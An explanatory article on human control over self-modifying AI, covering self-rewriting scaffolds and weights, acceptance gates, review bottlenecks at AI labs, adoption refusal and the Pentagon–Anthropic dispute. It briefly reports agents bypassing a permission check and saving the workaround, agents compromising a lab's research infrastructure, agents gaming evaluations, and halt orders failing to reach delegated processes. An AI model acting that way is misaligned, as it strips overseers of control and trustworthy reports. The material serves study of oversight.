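# Human intervention over self-modifying AI: adoption decisions, deployment controls and audits

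## What does it mean for an AI system to change its own code?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to the parts of itself that determine how it behaves. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines. The process in which AI repeatedly builds better AI is now called recursive self-improvement, and it remained theoretical for half a century. By late 2026, researchers had published programs that rewrite their own source code, a food-delivery company was retraining its customer-service model on that model's own mistakes, and leading AI developers were using each model to help build the next. People still make decisions at several points in each case. Whether a given decision changes the outcome depends first on what exactly is changing.

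### Weights and scaffold

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, has a language model at its centre. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and nobody writes them by hand. Around the model is ordinary software called the scaffold, or harness. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lists its typical parts: a system prompt (text that frames the task in every call to the model), code that carries out the model's requests to use tools, code that extracts the final answer from the model's output, and supporting infrastructure. The model itself only produces text, some of which the scaffold turns into commands that run or changes to files.

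So an agent's "own code" is its scaffold and, in a looser sense, its weights. It does not include everything the agent writes. A coding agent that repairs a client's website has changed the website, and tomorrow it will work exactly as it did today. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, therefore ask for more before they call an agent self-evolving: the change must alter a component of the agent, come out of the agent's experience, stay in place for later tasks, and make the later work better. They write the agent at round t as

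A(t) = (S(t), H(t), θ(t))

where S stands for assets such as memory and skills, H for the architecture, which includes the scaffold, and θ for the weights. Experience produces a candidate for the next version. If the candidate passes, it becomes A(t+1). If it fails, A(t+1) = A(t) and the agent carries on as before. The test or approval at that fork is the acceptance gate.

### Four cases that people confuse

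The shallowest change is to a system's instructions or memory. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill and applies it in later tasks, long after the original problem has gone. A person can open the skill file and delete it, but by then the agent may have built other skills from it.

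An agent can also rewrite its scaffold without changing its weights. In one experiment by Hebbar and colleagues, which involved sorting Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges, rewriting the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%. This is self-improvement only in a loose sense, because a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the rewriting. When the gains stalled, the same loop switched to training the weights, and accuracy reached 70.1%.

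Updating weights is the deepest of these changes, and it already happens in live products. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at Keeta, the food-delivery arm of the Chinese company Meituan. An outside model inspects live conversations, identifies which failures were the service model's fault, and writes a repair for the first wrong decision in each. The service model then trains on its own attempts at that decision, taught by a copy of itself that is given the repair. Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing. An engineer can't remove a fault from the weights by deleting a line, as they might with code. Zhou and colleagues observe that lessons become harder to trace or reverse the deeper they go, and in practice the usual remedy is rollback, which means restoring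 the whole earlier version.

A model can also write code for its successor. Strictly speaking, this is not self-modification, because the model stays the same while the training code and experiments it produces lead to a different model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, while people still chose the goals. Writing code for a successor is the case that most resembles Good's idea, even though no single program has to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement can run through a whole research operation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as each cycle adds to the capacity for the next.

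None of these labels settles how much say people have. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes in its definition that the agent decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. Zhou and colleagues allow for human approval. Conitzer asks whether a process still counts as recursive self-improvement if people approve every step, but is more concerned that people will approve changes they no longer understand because the AI argues that the changes are safe. One has to look at a particular loop to see what people decide.

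### One loop, step by step

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DGM-Hyperagents, a system built on the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine. In the earlier system, a coding agent edits its own code, but a routine that people wrote determines what it tries to improve. DGM-Hyperagents makes that routine editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two halves: a task agent, which does a job such as predicting whether a conference will accept a research paper, and a meta agent, which edits both halves. The self-improvement loop starts with one very simple hyperagent and runs as follows.

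1. **Pick a parent.** The software draws an agent from an archive of all the versions kept so far.
2. **Propose a change.** The parent's meta agent receives the location of its own code, the results of past evaluations and the number of rounds left. The first meta agent's entire instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.
3. **Run the child.** The new version attempts a small sample of tasks inside a sealed-off software container.
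4. **Score it.** A child that does well enough on the sample goes on to the rest. On the coding benchmark, it has to solve more than 40% of ten tasks before it gets the other fifty.
5. **Keep or discard it.** The archive takes in any child that is valid, roughly one that compiles, together with its score.
6. **Repeat,** for 80 rounds in coding and 100 in the joint run on paper review and robotics.

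Step 5 is easy to misread. A child does not have to beat its parent to survive. Low scorers stay in the archive as possible stepping stones, and the selection pressure comes back in step 1, where each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here m is the average score of the three best agents and n is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose the best three score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so that m is 0.6. If the agent that scores 0.7 has four children, it gets a weight of about 0.15. If the agent that scores 0.6 has none, it gets 0.5 and is more than three times as likely to be picked. A childless agent that scores 0.2 gets about 0.02, so it is unlikely to be picked but still can be.

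Across five runs of the loop, the median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so these figures overstate the improvement. But when the researchers held the meta agent fixed, the median stayed at 0, so much of the progress came from agents getting better at improving agents. Some agents wrote themselves a performance tracker and a long-term memory. The evidence that the loop beats human engineering is weaker. A version of the older system that people had tailored to the task by hand reached 0.59, and the difference between that and 0.71 was not statistically significant.

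Before the first round, people fixed the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the formula for choosing parents. The hyperagents could rewrite how they searched for improvements, but not how improvement was measured. They ran in containers with time and memory limits and no general internet access, and the system logged every prompt, tool call and code change. No person had to approve individual changes. Zhang and colleagues kept the outer parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. These limits are a design decision, and another team could set them differently. Zhang and colleagues name opening up the fixed parts as future work, and in a side experiment they had already let agents modify the parent selection.

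Keeta requires a new version to score at least as well as the deployed one, pass an online comparison with the model it would replace, and then get a person's approval before it takes over. Jiang and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop" because the improvement runs automatically while people control deployment. In the same scheme, "human-in-the-loop" means that people review each update, and a "closed loop" runs without people.

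### Where people can step in

From the first training run to the end of a system's use, there are eight points at which someone can intervene:

1. **Start training.** A developer decides whether to train a model or begin a self-improvement run, and sets what the run may alter.
2. **Accept a change.** A test or a person lets a proposed modification take lasting effect, or stops it.
3. **Use the model internally.** The developer puts its new model to work inside the company, often before any public release. If that work includes building the next model, this is the developer's own decision to adopt.
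4. **Release it.** The developer decides who outside may use the model, for what, and with which permissions and safeguards.
5. **Adopt it.** A customer or a government decides to start using the system. Declining, or giving it up later, is abstention.
6. **Monitor it.** People, software or another model watch what the system does while it runs.
7. **Audit it.** An independent examiner checks the system or the company against a standard, using evidence that the public cannot see.
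8. **Withdraw it.** The operator switches the system off or rolls it back.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, groups its principles for managing AI agents in much the same order: design and development, then testing and deployment, then operation and monitoring. This order works well enough for a product that doesn't change after release. But a system that modifies itself repeatedly returns to the stage where changes are accepted, even after customers have adopted it. Five rounds at Keeta produced six versions of the model, and a buyer who had carefully tested the first would have learned little about the sixth.

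How often people check the system also matters. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improvement loops, recommends that people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles and have an external way to halt the process. On that schedule, a run of 100 cycles gets five to ten reviews, and most changes have already shaped later ones by the time anyone looks. The external halt may also fail. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an order to stop may never reach the processes a system has handed off to others.

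### Control, oversight and meaningful choice

Some of these interventions act on the system and others only examine it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the first kind control and the second oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent a failure, for example by sandboxing the system, blocking a change or shutting the system down. Oversight reviews the system after the event or from the level of policy and management, and it often works by detecting a failure, repairing it or giving people a reason to avoid the next one. Audits are a form of oversight, and so is watching a live system, but a person who uses a stop button while watching is exercising control. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight prevents nothing unless it leads to some act of control. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault can only document it if nobody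 can withdraw the system.

Control can be hollow too. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to tick a box, with no provision for that person's judgment to count. Some way of telling a real decision from a ticked box is therefore necessary, and this reference uses a working test of its own, which is not an established standard. A choice is meaningful when the person making it has four things:

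- the information to judge what is at stake
- the time to use that information
- the authority to say no
- an alternative that would change the outcome

Suppose an engineer has two minutes before a release to approve a 3,000-line change that an agent has made to its own scaffold. She would have to read 25 lines a second to review it all, which is impossible. Besides the code, she has passing test results and a summary written by the agent that made the change. A longer deadline would be of limited help. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex systems is not meaningful, because even the people actively developing such systems often do not understand what a change will do. They have more confidence in tests and formal guarantees, though tests are also fallible.

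A reject button may not give a reviewer real authority. Conitzer doubts that a judge deciding on bail will ever go against software that has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and an engineer who holds up a whole team's release on a hunch is in a similar position. Whether she has a real alternative to approving the change depends on what happens after she rejects it. Her refusal has an effect if the old version keeps running, but very little if the agent resubmits the same code to the next reviewer on the rota.

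She could still make one good decision in those two minutes, which is to hold the release until tomorrow. She needs to know only that nobody has read the change and that the old version still works. That decision passes all four parts of the test, provided her company lets her make it.

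## Which decisions do people still make when AI does most of the development work?

At the leading AI developers, people still choose what to work on, decide what counts as success, judge the results and approve the code. They do much less of the work in between. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decided for themselves what to measure and publish.

### How much of the work AI does

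By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, partly because its software fails to credit Claude with some of the lines it wrote. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

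Neither number is a good measure of who decided what. Claude can write the merged code whether the engineer asked for a feature in one sentence or specified every function.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached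 at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

Even where Claude leads, a person has written the prompt and is supposed to be supervising, but how closely they supervise is harder to tell. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and having Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels of Claude's independence. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

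OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often the company's agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

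Part of the rise in the success rate may not be due to better agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to the Infobae article *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The success rate will rise if researchers learn to keep the awkward tasks for themselves and fall if they delegate more ambitious ones.

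Outsiders can check very little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR rated most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard metrics, including some that would track whether oversight keeps pace with the research.

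### What people kept

One project shows the division of labour between people and AI most clearly. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The project had a numerical score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of that gap it closed:

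share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. With a hypothetical floor of 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, the humans would have reached about 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, compared with perhaps 80 for two people working an ordinary week. But those 800 hours cost only about $18,000 in computing, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. According to Anthropic, the only meaningful role a person played was setting the direction.

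People chose the problem, picking one where progress was easy to score. They also wrote the scoring rule, which determined what the agents would pursue for 800 hours. People fixed the evaluator in the hyperagents experiment too. Finally, people had to judge what the 97% was worth. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so a company that looked only at the score would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

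Within a project, researchers also decide many times a day what to try next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make those decisions better. Its staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which the researcher had taken a detour. They showed several models the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as better in 64% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%.

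Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than its users. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Suppose a model chose every next step, and researchers go wrong at a share p of these moments. The judge would prefer the model's choice in a share 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of cases, which exceeds one half only if p is more than about 0.68. By this rough calculation, researchers would have to go wrong about two times in three before handing over every choice improved the results. A researcher who asked for a second opinion when she was stuck could benefit even if she went wrong much less often, provided she could tell that she was stuck. The judge in the test could identify the moments that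 had led nowhere because it had read to the end.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. An earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), states that people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company used this authority to pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

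Two other figures in the September report suggest how much people still steer the work at lower levels. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, so someone had been watching the agents closely enough to correct them. High-level planning also made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, but this is weaker evidence, since a decision about what to research next may take one sentence and the code that follows may take ten thousand lines.

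### Why human review became the bottleneck

Approving code is the human decision under the most immediate pressure. As Claude produced more of it, Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a share r of the original time, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

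overall speedup = 1 / (r + (1 − r) / s)

Suppose a code change used to take ten days, including two days of review. If AI makes the other eight days' work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.8 days and the change is ready in 2.8 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, review would still take two days, so the process could never become more than five times as fast.

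The same arithmetic explains why managers will want to cut review, which used to take 20% of the time and now takes 71%. Making everything else instantaneous would save another 0.8 days, while halving the review would save a full day. Review can therefore suffer even if nobody is careless, because cutting it now saves the most time. OpenAI similarly expects any research task that resists automation to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

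Reviewers also have more code to read. If each engineer merges eight times as much code and review hours stay the same, each line gets an eighth as much time as before. The eightfold figure may overstate the increase in useful output, but reviewers still have to read all of the code.

A developer in this position can hire more reviewers, accept a queue, check less, or give some of the checking to AI. Anthropic has at least partly chosen the last option. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website. Those bugs had got past skilled engineers, so catching them would be a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest. When Claude reviews code that Claude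 wrote, it may also miss the same kinds of errors it made while writing.

The people who remain in the process may understand less of what they approve. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and interprets this as a sign that the code works. The same trend would also appear if busy staff were checking less carefully. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents at OpenAI present as finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. A reviewer who checks only whether the task is marked complete will miss those mistakes.

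Estimates differ on how much review and other human work hold back overall progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and estimated that it would need productivity gains roughly ten times as large as those it saw to double its overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this conversion from productivity to progress, offering a guess that speeding up human labour about fivefold would be enough to double progress. In terms of Amdahl's law, the two disagree about how much of AI development faster workers can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to run.

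### Is human direction shrinking?

Anthropic believes that the human role is narrowing at every step. It expects people to go from writing code to only reviewing it, and then to choosing among experiments that AI can run. In response to the objection that choosing problems matters most, it argues that AI seldom advances by flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Models may also acquire research taste, the ability to tell which problems and results matter, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. Even if they never do, Anthropic expects each person to steer far more work than before.

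On 29 November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a state research body that tests advanced models, sent the prime minister a similar warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they were highly uncertain. The institute's opinion carries weight because it has tested unreleased models, but the passages reported in the news offer only its judgment, without measurements.

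The American research institute RAND found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, which describes a trend, whereas RAND describes how far that trend has gone. RAND's finding covers only disclosed systems, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the leading developers do not systematically report how much of their improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

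OpenAI has asked its staff who came up with the central ideas behind its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas to people. These are recollections from a small number of interviews, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a long conversation.

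Infobae reported that some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people have to review closely before anyone scales it up. TechRadar also lists planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses. If an agent can't tell promising results from poor ones, people still have to decide which to keep.

Everyday performance also falls short of the benchmarks. Anthropic cites METR's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Months later, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 46% of real research tasks that take two to four hours. This comparison is loose, because both the models and the tasks differ. Naam argues from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that forecasts based on them predict progress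 that is much too fast. The gap suggests that people will keep rescuing failed tasks for longer than the benchmarks imply, although OpenAI's success rate also doubled in seven months.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that it is "nonsense" to suppose that AIs will start producing better and better AIs by themselves. He argues that to do so, a system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Anthropic accepts that shortages of chips and electricity could slow progress. But an AI system can depend on people who don't direct it. Data centre technicians, for example, are needed for every training run but have no say in what the models learn.

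Bentley's objection therefore applies to full recursive self-improvement, in which people play no part. People could lose control of the research agenda well before that happens. One OpenAI researcher still believed that people had better ideas than AI, but had "no confidence" that this would last long.

People will probably not decide on a single day to let AI set the research agenda. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility may pass to AI gradually, with no obvious last model built by humans. A team might let agents choose the next experiment, then the next month's experiments, then the project, and find each step reasonable because the previous one went well. A developer that wants people to make this decision deliberately has to create an occasion for it, perhaps by requiring sign-off before agents may choose projects, or a waiting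 period before a new model may work on its successor.

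## How much can customers and governments achieve by refusing to adopt a system?

Every purchase gives a customer an occasion to decide how much work to hand over to AI, while a developer has to create one. Before a hospital connects a new system to its patient records, for example, someone has to sign a contract and can decline. If enough customers and governments used this power well, it might matter less how a developer had built a system or how often the system rewrote itself.

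### The case for adoption as the main lever

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a person or firm decides to adopt a product, and its use then spreads as organisations and laws adjust. A laboratory breakthrough changes little until the later steps follow, and each of them takes time.

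Refusing a product takes little technical knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's internal tests suggested high accuracy, but in hospitals the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One cause was that the model had learned from a variable recording whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A hospital would have had to study the training data to find that fault, but it could have declined the tool or insisted on a trial knowing only that a supplier's own tests are weak evidence of how a tool will perform on its wards.

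The timing also favours the buyer. Before the purchase, the old way of working is still in use and staff still have the skills for it, which they may later lose. So a buyer usually has the time, authority and alternative needed for a meaningful choice, and can decide with less information than an engineer who has to approve a code change.

A customer also controls much of what a system can act on. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model that can send payments itself has much more power than the same model drafting payments for a clerk to check. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, and want people to focus on preventing capability from turning into power.

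Their evidence that institutions determine how fast technology is adopted is partly historical. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. In a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk prediction, they found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. And although 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now more than two years old.

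All of this shows that adoption has been slow, but not that anybody chose to slow it. If people hold back mainly because a product is awkward to use, a better product removes the obstacle. Something like this happened with ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Narayanan said in an interview with O'Reilly that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users had been using them on a given day. He and Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. They treat the episode as an example of how far adoption lags behind capability. It also shows a developer closing that gap with one product change, after which many of the new users were using thinking models without having decided to adopt them.

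In the newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to AI that improves itself. They argue that many limits on AI systems lie outside the systems, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. This is persuasive where the limit is an institution's consent. However much a diagnostic model rewrites itself, a regulator must still approve it and a hospital must still adopt it. The argument is weaker where the limit is software, because a more capable system may find a way around a password or a sandbox. OpenAI's agents were able to compromise the company's research infrastructure without any outside customer needing to adopt a system.

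### What a refusal can't reach

The earliest user of a new model is usually the company that built it. In 2023 Anthropic's staff had begun using chatbots to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. By 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that the company merged. That change took about three years, whereas factories took four decades to adopt electricity. Anthropic didn't have to negotiate with an outside supplier or get permission from customers. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. A model may already have helped to build its successor by the time a customer can turn it down, and only the developer could prevent that, by not using the model itself.

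Attackers also don't have to wait for a procurement process. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to their reply, Thompson accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but thought its dangers, such as cyberattacks, justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow work of organisational adoption. Their remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose, among other things, using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. A hospital that refused all AI would give up this defence and still be exposed to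 the attacks.

Most people also cannot refuse a system that someone else uses on them. A court may buy software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a child protection agency may buy a model that flags families for investigation. The purchase affects the defendant and the parents, but they have no say in it. They may be able to complain, sue or vote, but only after the decision to adopt.

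### Does competition make refusal futile?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Organisations would gradually hand over work and decisions to AI because it did them better, and those that resisted would eventually lose out to those that did not. If this is right, refusal by some organisations would not stop adoption. The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others.

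Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that option, because they assume it will outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. This had not happened by May 2026, when Thompson's essay appeared. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable. These figures are weak evidence about the effects of more capable systems.

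The next step in the argument is that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe rival wins. But they think that lighter controls, such as audits and automatic stops, burden firms much less, and that careless companies suffer for their failures. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry on safety, while Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down. Competition alone did not produce that result, since a regulator had to revoke the licence. Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies neglected safety for as long as the harm fell on others. So caution puts a firm at a disadvantage mainly where buyers can't see the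 danger and nobody penalises firms for it.

A company that refuses to adopt AI can survive if its profit margin is large enough for it to match its competitors' lower prices. Suppose that AI saves its adopters an amount equal to 5% of sales, and they pass all of it on in lower prices. A supermarket that earns 3% on its sales would make a loss if it matched those prices without using AI. A law firm that earns 30% would remain comfortably profitable. Schools and courts face no such competition, so a government can refuse AI in its own offices for longer than most companies can. Its army is an exception because it has to compete with other armies.

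Strikes and boycotts work because companies need workers and customers. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does the work, wages will disappear and strikes and boycotts will lose their force, while the companies that profit can spend their money on influencing politics and culture. That would make the loss hard to reverse. Labour's share of income had been stable for over a century when they wrote, so this part of the argument is a forecast. People can check it by tracking that share, which would fall if they are right, even if the economy as a whole kept growing.

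*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this type assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. A few customers' refusals would not interrupt it, but widespread refusal might if it left developers unable to pay for training.

The argument therefore applies strongly to a single firm with thin margins that refuses alone, but much less to a rule that binds all competitors, because no firm loses business by keeping human oversight if every firm has to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would agree on such rules once companies had grown rich from AI and were lobbying against them. By their reasoning, refusal is more effective now, while companies still depend on human workers and customers, than it will be later.

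### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense stopped using Anthropic's models in a dispute that began as a negotiation over the terms of adoption. Each side refused something the other wanted.

The department had started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to a court filing by Anthropic described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract. Two months later, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

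Anthropic had a strong bargaining position because Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Defence officials argued that the military should not have to negotiate with a supplier over lawful uses of a tool it had bought, and that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. If so, the two clauses should have added few restrictions on the military, but somebody would still have had to decide what they covered. The two sides had already disagreed over whether the clauses ruled out Claude's use in one overseas operation.

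Talks broke down in February, and on the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the war.

In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time the government had done this to an American company. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Companies working for the Pentagon had the same deadline to stop using the products in that work. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical activities with no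 viable alternative.

### Two laws and two rulings

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that the government could "just not buy" a model that didn't meet its needs. The company objected to the supply-risk label, which affects purchases by the department's contractors as well as its own. Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

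| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a system |
| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
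| Why the department acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) that the department was free to choose its AI supplier but that its broad measures against Anthropic were illegal. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech and had acted without first giving it a proper hearing. The department kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

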